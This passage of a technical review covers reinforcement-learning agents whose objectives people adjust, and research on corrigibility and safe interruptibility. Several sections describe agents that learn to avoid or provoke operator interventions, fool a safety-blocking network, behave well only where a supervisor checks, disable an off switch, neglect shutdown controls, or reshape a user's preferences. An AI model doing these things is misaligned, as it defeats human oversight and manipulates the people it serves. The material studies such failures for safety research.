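When the weights changed suddenly, a conditioned network trained only on the current weights did worse than one that never received the weights. Also training it on past weights reduced its regret from 0.347 to 0.253. Using diverse replay instead, which retains varied past experience, helped more and reduced regret to 0.210. When the weights changed gradually, neither addition helped much, because the changing weights already provided variety.

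The separate networks are the neural version of the 2005 method. They did well when each price lasted for 50,000 steps but very badly when prices kept moving, because no network had time to learn accurate values before the next change. Learning can therefore require a minimum dwell time between changes, even for an agent that is physically stable at any switching rate. A single network conditioned on the weights largely avoids this problem by sharing what it learns across them.

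Abels and colleagues argue against training for all weights beforehand because the agent would lose return while training on settings nobody has asked for. This objection is fair when all training happens during deployment, but not for a cart that can train in a simulator. Their agent always received the current weights, which a program chose at random. The results show that an agent can keep learning while its weights change, but not whether it can work out what a person wants.

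Later work has often frozen the conditioned policy instead. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) reports that a simulated humanoid changed behaviour smoothly when its weights switched during a run. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) claims that multi-objective methods break when weights shift online, which is too sweeping given such results. It also suggests that an agent might infer new weights from a few corrections, a step that Minecart does not include.

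In two papers, the agent adapts without relearning its skills. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes a conditioned policy and trains a second network to choose the weights it is conditioned on. The second network changes the weights less often than the policy acts, and its training penalises abrupt changes. These measures act as a dwell time and a soft rate limit on the automatic adjustments. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) give each objective its own policy, and the policies bid for control based on the urgency of their objectives. When an objective appears or disappears, the system adds or removes a policy. This requires all the objectives to be of one kind, such as reaching different targets.

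### When one level of an agent changes under another

A related problem arises in agents that divide the work between two policies. The higher-level policy sets a subgoal every few steps, and the lower-level policy chooses actions to reach it. Suppose the cart's higher level often chose a narrow aisle while the lower level still scraped the shelves there. Its stored experience links that subgoal with low returns. Once the lower level has learned to steer, or an operator has made it more careful, that link no longer holds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the higher level has trouble separating the effects of its own choices from changes in the level below.

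*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed relabelling the old experience. Its algorithm, HIRO, looks for the subgoal that would make the current lower level most likely to take the recorded actions, and stores it in place of the original. If the instruction "3 metres forward" once moved the cart only 2 metres, and the lower level has since become accurate, the new label is "2 metres forward". HIRO chooses among ten candidates: the original subgoal, the movement that occurred, and eight random variations on that movement.

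On simulated tasks with a four-legged "ant", the best policies reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts, pushed a block aside to reach a target in 92%, and pushed a block into a chasm and crossed it in 66%. An agent without relabelling did fairly well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the lower level first and then freezing it, which removes the problem. This worked better for gathering apples in an open space, so they concluded that their correction was still imperfect. It did worse on the harder tasks because the lower level needed to keep learning as the ant reached new places.

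Later researchers found faults in relabelling. A simpler method labels each stretch of experience with the place the agent reached, but *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) objects that this label fits the old lower level, not the current one. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, add that two routes to the same place can earn different rewards, and that when HIRO changes a label, the original subgoal gets no direct update. Their method still relabels stretches of experience, but it also learns from single steps. The effect of turning the cart's wheels does not depend on the subgoal the cart was pursuing, so any recorded step can update the value of any subgoal, as long as the method tracks how many steps remain until the next higher-level decision.

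The combined method, which gave single steps 5% of the weight in training, raised success on the chasm task from 9.6% to 32.8% over five paired runs. The 95% interval for the gain was 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. The 9.6% comes from Liu and Jing's own implementation of HIRO, so it isn't comparable with the original 66%. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) still used HIRO's relabelling. But many modern methods train the levels separately, according to *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026). *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) makes each level depend less on the others.

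A person who adjusts a learning agent faces much the same problem as the higher level. The operator learns what a setting of 0.6 does, but the agent keeps learning, and the effect of 0.6 changes. Designers can't relabel the operator's memory, so they may have to keep the meaning of each setting fixed while the agent improves.

### Learning from a push

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, study a robot that has to infer the weights from physical corrections. A person pushes a robot arm away from a pitcher, and the robot should learn to carry cups further from pitchers. It keeps an estimate of the person's weights, compares the state after the push with the state it would have reached alone, and updates:

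new estimate = old estimate + α × g

Here α is the learning rate. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as height and distance from the pitcher, g is the change the push caused in each feature. A person who pushes too hard can make the arm alternate between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, and can keep correcting it without ever getting the intended result.

Mehta and colleagues treat the estimate itself as the state of a dynamical system that should settle at the person's true weights. Their Lyapunov function is the squared distance between the two. If e is the true weights minus the estimate, an update reduces this distance when

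‖e − αg‖² < ‖e‖², or equivalently α‖g‖² < 2(e · g)

With a single weight, an update reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the error. The same limit applies to an operator who corrects a cart without delay. With several weights, a careless movement can increase the overall error even if it improves one of them. Suppose the robot's weight on distance from the pitcher is too low by 1 and its weight on height is already right. A push that changes the two weights by (0.5, 0.8) reduces the overall error from 1 to 0.94. A push that changes them by (0.5, 0.9) increases it to 1.03, although it improves the distance weight by the same amount.

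The robot can't check this condition while it works, because it doesn't know e. StROL therefore adds a correction ĝ to the learning rule, so that each update uses g + ĝ. A small neural network, trained in advance, computes ĝ. The training uses simulated people whose wishes come from the designer's guess about what users are likely to want, and whose pushes contain random errors. It minimizes the average of α²‖g + ĝ‖² − 2α e · (g + ĝ), so that more of these imperfect pushes satisfy the condition. The size of ĝ never exceeds that of g, so the correction can cancel a push's effect, double it or turn it by up to a right angle, but can't reverse it. Without such a limit, the network could pull every estimate towards the wishes it was trained on, and nobody could teach the robot anything else.

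In the user study, 12 people taught a real arm three ways of carrying a cup, using StROL and two rival methods. One rival updates only the weight that best matches each push, which filters out accidents but slows learning. The other ignores pushes that match none of its weights, so it may learn nothing from a clumsy teacher. StROL led to significantly lower regret (F = 9.1) and less time spent correcting (F = 5.6). Based on these F values, the choice of method accounts for about 45% of the variation in regret and 34% of the variation in correction time, after setting aside average differences between people. With the rival methods, some participants corrected for a long time without success and others gave up.

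Participants also rated StROL as more intuitive, but the test treats each person's three tasks as if they came from three different people, which overstates the certainty. Participants watched the ideal motion before each task, so they all knew exactly what to teach, which made the robot's task easier. The robot also kept nothing it had learned from one trial to the next. The study therefore shows faster learning within one interaction, but it does not test the larger promise that people will need fewer adjustments over the weeks. In simulations, StROL had no advantage over the simpler methods when people wanted something its designer had not expected.

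### When people step in

StROL has to assume what people's errors look like, whereas *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured them. Eight people with experience controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They took over when they thought it necessary, which produced about 40,000 steps of human control. Although a takeover replaces the agent's actions and not its intent, an agent can treat either kind of correction as evidence of what the person wants.

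Earlier models of takeovers often assume that people react to a bad action. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score every step. The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover scored about the same as its other actions, but progress had stalled or reversed in the steps before. A model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the takeover steps in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. However, only 17.5% of the steps flagged by the stalled-progress model were real takeovers.

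The corrections were not very good either. By the reference policy's estimates, a person's action made the remaining time to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations recorded separately. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. These figures may be somewhat unfair to the participants, because people often solved a task differently, such as by grasping an object from the other side, and the reference policy may underrate a grasp it rarely uses.

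Several earlier methods look doubtful in this light. HG-DAgger trains the agent to imitate the corrections, which assumes they are good. RLIF penalises what the agent did just before a takeover. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the overridden action, and treats the absence of a takeover as approval. But if people step in only after a long stall, the last action before a takeover did little to cause it, and a person who hasn't intervened may still be waiting. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method, unlike an earlier one, does not explicitly account for human delay.

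Q-OIL uses corrections as hints about where to explore. It adds a small bonus b to the reward for steps under human control, and keeps two value estimates with different training targets:

task estimate: reward + γ × task estimate of the next step

optimistic estimate: reward + b + γ × task estimate of the next step

The policy follows the optimistic estimate, so it tries the kind of action the person took. The task estimate never includes the bonus, which prevents the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. If γ = 0.99, b = 0.5, a takeover lasts 20 steps and success earns 1, a single estimate would value the start of the takeover at about 9.1 from bonuses alone, and the state ten steps earlier at 8.2. The agent would then value getting stuck more than finishing the task. Peng and colleagues saw an agent misbehave to provoke takeovers when they rewarded it for being taken over. In Q-OIL's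 tests, performance with a single estimate fell as the bonus grew, but with two estimates it was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The bonus also matters less as the agent improves, because takeovers then make up a smaller share of its experience.

With four people supervising two simulated tasks, Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods and needed fewer takeovers. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while the strongest rival never succeeded. People controlled the robot for 18% of training steps with Q-OIL and 25% with the rival. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the rival in three of ten, but with so few attempts, a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. When a simulated supervisor gave perfect corrections, imitation did about as well as Q-OIL,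 so the main flaw in the earlier methods is what they assume about people.

Q-OIL can treat corrections as hints because a separate reward indicates whether it has completed the task. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) similarly uses human corrections to choose the directions in which a robot may change its movements, and the task reward to choose the change. Neither method fully works for matters of taste, because no reward in the warehouse measures whether the operator likes the way the cart drives. The adjustments may be the only evidence the agent has of that preference.

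### What one correction can mean

The reason for an adjustment is often unclear. An operator who turns the speed weight down may dislike fast driving, be carrying glass, have seen children in the aisle, or have heard a wheel squeak. The agent should learn something different from each of the first three and nothing from the squeak. A push on a robot arm is also ambiguous because it changes height, tilt and distance at once, so it can be unclear which change the person intended.

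A designer can narrow down the possible causes by assuming which ones are likely, as StROL does, or by giving people a more specific way to make corrections. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that earlier methods in StROL's line all use the robot's displacement as feedback, and it lets the person change the scene as well. Moving only the pitcher shows more clearly that the pitcher was the problem. Late corrections are easier to handle, because the agent can spread the blame over the whole stall. Random inconsistency averages out over many corrections, but a consistent bias, such as always pushing too hard, does not.

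A temporary preference is harder to learn from, because a correction that is clear today may not apply tomorrow. Suppose the operator usually wants a speed weight of 0.7 but sets it to 0.2 for one day to carry glass. The cart keeps a default weight, and each correction moves that default a fixed fraction of the way towards the requested weight. The cart drives fast if the default is above 0.58, and the operator corrects the cart on any morning it starts with the wrong plan.

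| Share learned per correction | Unwanted careful mornings after one day of glass | Corrections needed to learn a lasting change to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

At a share of 0.5, one day of glass reduces the default to 0.45, and the operator has to correct the cart on each of the next two mornings. Learning then creates adjustments instead of saving them. A cart that learns slowly avoids this but takes longer to adapt when the operator's preference has really changed. No share is best for both a one-day change and a lasting one, because the cart receives the same input on the first day of each.

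With more information, the agent can tell temporary adjustments from lasting ones. If the cart's inputs include the load, it can learn to drive carefully with glass without changing its default. The operator could also mark a change as "just for today" or "from now on", which takes a second and removes the guesswork if the operator remembers to do it. A robot that forgets everything between sessions, as in the StROL study, avoids making temporary adjustments permanent but also loses the lasting ones.

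Abels and colleagues' conditioned network also avoids this problem, because it learns how to carry out each setting but not which setting to prefer. A day of carrying glass makes the cart better at careful driving and leaves its default unchanged. But the operator still has to turn the dial for every load of glass.

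## Shielding the agent's learning from the adjustments

An agent that learns from adjustments can also learn to avoid them. If the operator's interventions reduce the cart's reward, training will reinforce anything that makes them rarer, which includes driving better but also staying out of the operator's sight or disabling the control. If interventions bring reward, training reinforces whatever provokes them, as Peng and colleagues found when they rewarded an agent for takeovers. The agent can learn these behaviors without understanding people. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which a second network blocked an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled that network. On this view, the agent should obey every adjustment but learn its task as though nobody had made one.

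*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, the operator has to shut it down and carry it inside. If each trip counts as one job, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator's interventions changed what the robot learned, even though the designer's reward was right.

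### The cart and the crowded aisle

Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Suppose the cart can take a long route, which earns 6, or a short aisle, where it earns nothing for entering and then 10 for driving through. People often cross the aisle, so the operator stops half of the cart's runs there, and a stopped run earns 0. Rewards are not discounted.

Q-learning is the rule from the previous section, which values an action by its reward plus the value of the best next action. A close relative called Sarsa uses the next action that the cart really takes, including a stop that the operator imposed. The two rules value entering the aisle differently:

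Q-learning: 0 + the larger of 10 and 0 = 10

Sarsa: 0 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The Q-learning cart keeps using the aisle, and the Sarsa cart switches to the long route. The Sarsa cart switches whenever the operator stops more than 40% of runs, and an unlucky streak of stops can make it switch even when the overall rate is lower. If each stop lowers its estimate of the aisle's value by a tenth, five in a row reduce the estimate from 10 to 5.9. The cart then seldom enters the aisle, so it seldom gets the experience that would correct the estimate.

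Ignoring the stops reduces what the Q-learning cart earns. As long as the stops continue, it earns 5 per run on average, but it could earn 6 by taking the long route.

The result also depends on how the software records a stop. Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so the log records that the cart took the action "stop" in the aisle. If the log instead records the action "continue" with no reward, Q-learning will estimate the value of continuing at only 5, and the cart will avoid the aisle after all.

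### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as a mixture of two policies. In each state the agent follows

θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × base policy

The interruption policy might be to stop or to back away from a ledge. I is 1 when the operator presses the button and 0 otherwise (the definition also allows values in between), and θ is the probability that the agent obeys the press. An agent is safely interruptible if its base policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task, even though θ rises to 1 during training, which means it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

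They proved that Q-learning meets this definition and standard Sarsa does not, for worlds with finitely many states where the agent can always reach any state from any other. Sarsa meets it after a small change to its update, which uses an action drawn from the base policy instead of the imposed one when the operator interrupts, so the cart's learned value for the aisle is again 10.

The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is why θ may have to start below 1. If the operator stopped the cart every time it entered the aisle, and the cart always obeyed, the cart would never learn the value of driving through. One schedule that works is to explore with probability c/√n on the nth visit to a state and to set θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. If there are m possible actions, the agent takes each one with probability at least cc′/(mn)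 on that visit. The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often.

The number of times the agent tries each action has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. With four actions, c = c′ = 1 and an operator who presses the button on every visit, an action that neither policy favours gets only about 3.6 tries in the first million visits. Around the hundredth visit, the agent still ignores one press in ten. Lowering c′ makes it more obedient but slows its learning further. For an emergency stop, θ should be 1 from the start. The guarantee can still hold in the crowded aisle, because the cart can explore on the half of its runs that the operator leaves alone.

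Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run and that learns to act well in any deterministic, computable world. They offered this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being shut down. They left open whether every kind of learning algorithm can have the property, including those that search directly for a good policy, and how to handle scheduled interruptions. If the operator parks the cart at 2 a.m. every night, the cart should not resist, but it also should not set off with a load at 1:59, as it might if it learned as though the stop would never come.

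### Which learning rules adapt to a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt showed that whether a learning rule is off-policy or on-policy does not predict which agents adapt to interruptions. An off-policy rule such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, whereas an on-policy rule such as Sarsa learns about the policy in use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, had attributed the difference between the two rules to this distinction.

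Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a rule to the usual states, actions and rewards. The rule gives the probability that each action is executed, based on the current state and the agent's whole policy. The model covers emergency stops, limits on actions, damaged motors, and a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act. An agent can escape such a rule by steering towards states where the rule constrains it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also learn a policy that looks acceptable to the supervisor.

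They compared four learning rules. Q-learning ignores the modifications. So does "virtual" Sarsa, even though it is on-policy, because it updates with the action its own policy would have chosen. "Empirical" Sarsa updates with the executed action, so it accounts for future modifications but not for modifications to its current action. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward, adapt to the modifications in every way that increases reward.

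In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. Each rule produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

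| Learning rule | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest behaviour, for comparison | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

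The evolution strategy scored highest by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring agents may be the most desirable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The same insensitivity can do harm. In two further tests, the agent could either disable its off switch or drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, and the other two rules did the reverse. Virtual Sarsa was less consistent about leaving the switch alone, probably because of a fixed learning rate. A cart that ignores every change to its actions will also not learn to correct for a worn wheel that pulls it to the left. The designer can handle both cases by recording the operator's stops as actions and the wheel's effects as part of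 the world, but must then decide in advance which disturbances the agent should learn about.

### Paying the agent for a change of goal

A stop changes what the agent does for a while, but a new setting changes what it earns. Suppose the cart expects a total reward of 10 if the dial stays on fast and 4 if the operator turns it to careful. An agent that maximises total reward would then accept any cost below 6 to keep the operator away from the dial. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, is to make up the difference. In the version that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, set out, the agent receives a one-off payment at the change:

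payment = expected reward under the old goal − expected reward under the new goal

Here the compensating reward is 10 − 4 = 6, so the cart gets 4 + 6 = 10 if the operator turns the dial and 10 if not, and it gains nothing by preventing the change. If the cart expected 15 under the new goal, the compensating reward would be −5, and the cart would gain nothing by provoking the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that such an agent pursues the old goal as well as possible before the change and the new one as well as possible afterwards. The compensating reward has to be based on the agent's own estimates. If a designer sets it at 6 but the agent expects only 3 under the new goal, the agent still gains 1 by keeping the old one.

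Their running example is a robot at a concert whose first job is to give wristbands to adults. It later switches to serving drinks and earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing a wristband. Staff check 1% of guests and penalise mistakes. Giving everyone a wristband is worth 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to guests who look old enough, so the robot gives one to everyone, including teenagers. If an adjustment to its reward at the change of job cancels the reward it expects from serving drinks, the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults.

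Some adjustable agents do not need this shielding. ACORD and Behavior Shaping draw their settings at random during training, and the agent cannot affect the draw, so it cannot learn to influence the settings. An incentive to influence them can arise once an agent keeps learning with a real operator, whose adjustments depend on how the agent behaves.

### Why an indifferent agent neglects its controls

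Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to a shutdown button and found a serious side effect. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it. Suppose the cart is about to attach a motorised trailer, and connecting the trailer to the operator's dial carries a penalty of 0.01. Without the connection, the trailer won't respond to a request for careful driving and will do a lot of damage.

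| Trailer | Value under old goal | Value under new goal | Payment | Total if the operator turns the dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the dial | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Not connected | 10.01 | −100 | 110.01 | 10.01 |

The compensatory reward offsets the damage, so the cart leaves the trailer unconnected to save 0.01. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the harm. An agent that gains nothing from preventing a change also gains nothing from keeping it possible. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would also neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensatory reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal to make the method more stable.

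The version that Soares and colleagues analysed can also lead an agent to press its own button, because the payment is based on the reward the agent would expect if nobody pressed. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected reward from just watching the toss is 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected reward without a press is then 10, and the payment rises to match. An agent without access to the button could do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

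Later work fixed part of this problem. *Causal indifference*, which *Human Control* (2023) describes, scores each plan as if an outsider imposed the instruction regardless of what the agent did. With fixed weights of 0.9 for the old setting and 0.1 for the new one, connecting the trailer scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 and leaving it unconnected scores about −1, so the cart connects it. The cart still gains nothing by influencing the operator, because no plan can change the weights. But it also has no incentive to keep the operator properly informed, so it could obey every setting and never report that its brakes are failing. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) goes further and proves that one agent design is corrigible in a broad range of worlds, provided those worlds satisfy certain conditions about preserving the agent's reward function.

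*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers worlds in which an agent can, among other things, switch itself off or replace all its future rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. It proves that no single reward function, maximised as a discounted sum, can meet all five of the criteria of Soares and colleagues across all such worlds. The theorem has little bearing on a warehouse cart, which cannot rewrite its rewards. It also does not rule out designs that keep safety separate from the task reward.

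*The Veto Variable* (2026) still counts stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem and describes two alternatives. Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they prefer neither a shorter run nor a longer one. Paul Christiano argues that training which rewards deference may make an agent more corrigible over time, because small errors would correct themselves. *The Veto Variable* conjectures the opposite but acknowledges that no existing result settles the question.

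Designers can also protect the control directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through mechanisms that operate outside its reasoning and that it cannot tamper with. A hard-wired stop button on the cart fits this description and works regardless of what the cart has learned. The button is probably enough for a cart, but Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on such barriers against an agent that has a reason to bypass them, since a very capable agent may find a way its designers missed.

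### When the agent can change the person

An agent that cannot turn the dial can still influence the person who does. Suppose the cart gets a reward for every hour the operator leaves the dial alone. It can earn this reward by learning how the operator wants it to drive, or by getting the operator used to fast driving.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the person's reward function change during the run, partly in response to the agent's actions. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. In his original state, Bob rates this at −100. Once it has turned him into a believer, he rates it at +100. If the system does so three times, the total depends on which Bob does the rating:

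| Whose preferences count | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100, −100, −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100, +100, +100 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | +100, +100, +100 | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will therefore turn him into a believer if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks maximise roughly this quantity. Planning over fewer steps removes this incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust only later, so a system with a short horizon will favour it.

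Fixing the preferences at the start is the closest equivalent to shielding, since later changes to them no longer affect what the agent pursues. This protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one and draws him back in if he loses interest. Asking him for his preferences again every month may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

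They compared eight such objectives, and each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Under one of the cautious ones, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. They add that one cannot tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate, since the same numbers could describe a change most people would welcome.

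### What the agent misses by ignoring adjustments

The case for shielding assumes that the task reward is already right. Orseau and Armstrong state this assumption, and it holds in their rain example. It fails in the crowded aisle because the reward leaves out the people who cross there, so the cart can learn about them only from the operator's stops. The Q-learning cart keeps driving into the aisle and relies on the operator every time. Over 1,000 runs it needs about 500 stops, and an operator who misses one in a hundred will miss about five. The Sarsa cart takes the long route, which the operator would prefer, even though Sarsa fails the test of safe interruptibility. But if disabling the stop button had been easier than taking the long route, the cart could have learned to do that under the same rule.

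Both ways of handling human interventions remain current. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, mentions both algorithms that neither seek nor prevent interruptions and methods that treat overrides as demonstrations or feedback. A designer could combine the two by having one part of the system use people's corrections to learn what they want, as in the previous section, while the part that learns the task excludes the interruptions from its learning.

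This only moves the problem, because the agent again has a reason to influence corrections that determine its goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, reports a full solution for agents that assign a probability to each goal they might have, but adds that this design may be too restrictive. Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about the goal is enough. They imagine an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and does not yet know which drug provides more of it. It would learn from people's reactions, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

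The agent should also ask for some adjustments. Most work on shutdown requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause it, because an agent may be right to encourage people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. A cart with failing brakes should call for someone to stop it, and it can learn to do so only if being stopped affects what it learns.

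## Whether a change of setting does only what was asked

An operator who turns up the cart's speed weight wants it to go faster without passing closer to the shelves or abandoning its load. All the approaches described so far need settings that change little besides what the operator intended, and researchers have begun to test whether they do. Most experiments hold one setting for a whole run and then compare runs, which shows the effect of each setting but not what happens when someone changes it. Experiments that change the setting during a run are rarer, and most use cruder measures.

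### Measuring the response and the leak

Huang and colleagues scored each of their humanoid's five styles, such as arm swing, from 0 to 1. To test one style's weight, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 evenly spaced values, split the remaining weight equally among the other four styles, and held each combination for whole runs. Responsiveness is the average slope of a style's score as its own weight rises. Because the values are evenly spaced, the scores in between cancel out, which leaves

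responsiveness = (score at 0.95 − score at 0.05) / 0.9

Leakage is the average absolute value of the same slope for the other four styles. Selectivity is responsiveness divided by leakage.

Leakage can include changes the operator requested, as the cart shows. Dividing its rewards by 10 puts them on a similar scale. As the speed weight goes from 0.05 to 0.95, the speed score rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and the smoothness score falls from 0.9 to 0.2. This gives a responsiveness of 0.56, a leakage of 0.78 and a selectivity of only 0.71, even though the cart follows its weights exactly. Because the weights sum to one, raising the speed weight lowers the smoothness weight, so the operator requested much of this leakage. On the humanoid, each of the other four weights falls by a quarter as much as the tested weight rises. If every style followed its own weight along the same straight line and nothing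 else affected it, selectivity would be 4, so 4 is a fairer benchmark for the humanoid than a leakage of zero.

The slope also doesn't show how the score changes between the two ends, so a sudden jump can give the same slope as a smooth rise. Rank accuracy, the share of pairs of weights in which the higher weight gives the higher score, partly makes up for this. The cart's rank accuracy is 0.51 (54 of 105 pairs), about what random behaviour would get. Its score never falls as the weight rises, but the cart has only two plans, so many pairs tie, and ties count as failures.

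### Five style weights on a humanoid

The five styles were energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. A separate reward with a fixed weight kept the robot walking at the right speed and in the right direction. Huang and colleagues compared four ways of combining the objectives during training. The first combines them earliest, by adding the weighted rewards at every step and learning from the total. The second estimates, for each objective, how much better an action turned out than expected (the action's advantage), and adds these estimates. The third combines the objectives later still, limiting each one's influence on the policy separately and then adding the resulting losses. The fourth, PCGrad, computes a separate update for each objective and removes the parts that work against the others before adding the updates.

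In the first of two software frameworks, ProtoMotions, they trained each version three times and held the style weights fixed in every test run.

| Objectives combined as | Responsiveness | Leakage | Selectivity | Task score | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| Advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.41 | 8.0% |
| Losses | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.41 | 7.9% |
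| Updates (PCGrad) | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.39 | 8.4% |

Combining the rewards early gave about twice the response and two and a half times the leakage. The task score also nearly doubled, so the more selective robots were worse at walking as instructed. The differences in response and leakage were much larger than the variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that combining the rewards early prevents the training program from stopping one objective from dominating the others or leaking into them.

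The averages conceal large differences between the sliders, as the results for two of the methods show.

| Style | Response, rewards | Leakage, rewards | Response, advantages | Leakage, advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.295 | 0.441 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Arm swing | 0.703 | 0.152 | 0.240 | 0.038 |
| Foot clearance | 0.790 | 0.290 | 0.575 | 0.331 |
| Step width | 0.315 | 0.167 | 0.297 | 0.076 |
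| Smoothness | 0.165 | 0.375 | 0.009 | 0.037 |

When advantages were combined, the smoothness slider did almost nothing, and its rank accuracy of 0.53 was close to chance. Sliders that barely change anything also leak little, which explains part of the low average leakage. For foot clearance, the style that responded best, combining advantages gave a weaker response and slightly more leakage than combining rewards. Step width gives the strongest support for combining advantages, since the response was nearly the same and the leakage was less than half. When rewards were combined, the energy and smoothness sliders changed the other styles more than their own, so an operator who asks that robot for smoother movement can expect something else to change as well.

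The second framework, MimicKit, used a different humanoid and different recorded movements. Here the target speed changed during each run, but the style weights did not. An appendix adds a "reactive steering" version, in which the target direction changed at the same moments as the speed. Each version was trained separately, again three times.

| Objectives combined as | Response, direction fixed | Response, direction changing | Leakage, direction fixed | Leakage, direction changing | Falls, direction fixed | Falls, direction changing |
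|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.510 | 0.479 | 0.402 | 0.365 | 0.34% | 0.26% |
| Advantages | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.319 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| Losses | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.352 | 0.315 | 0.32% | 0.17% |

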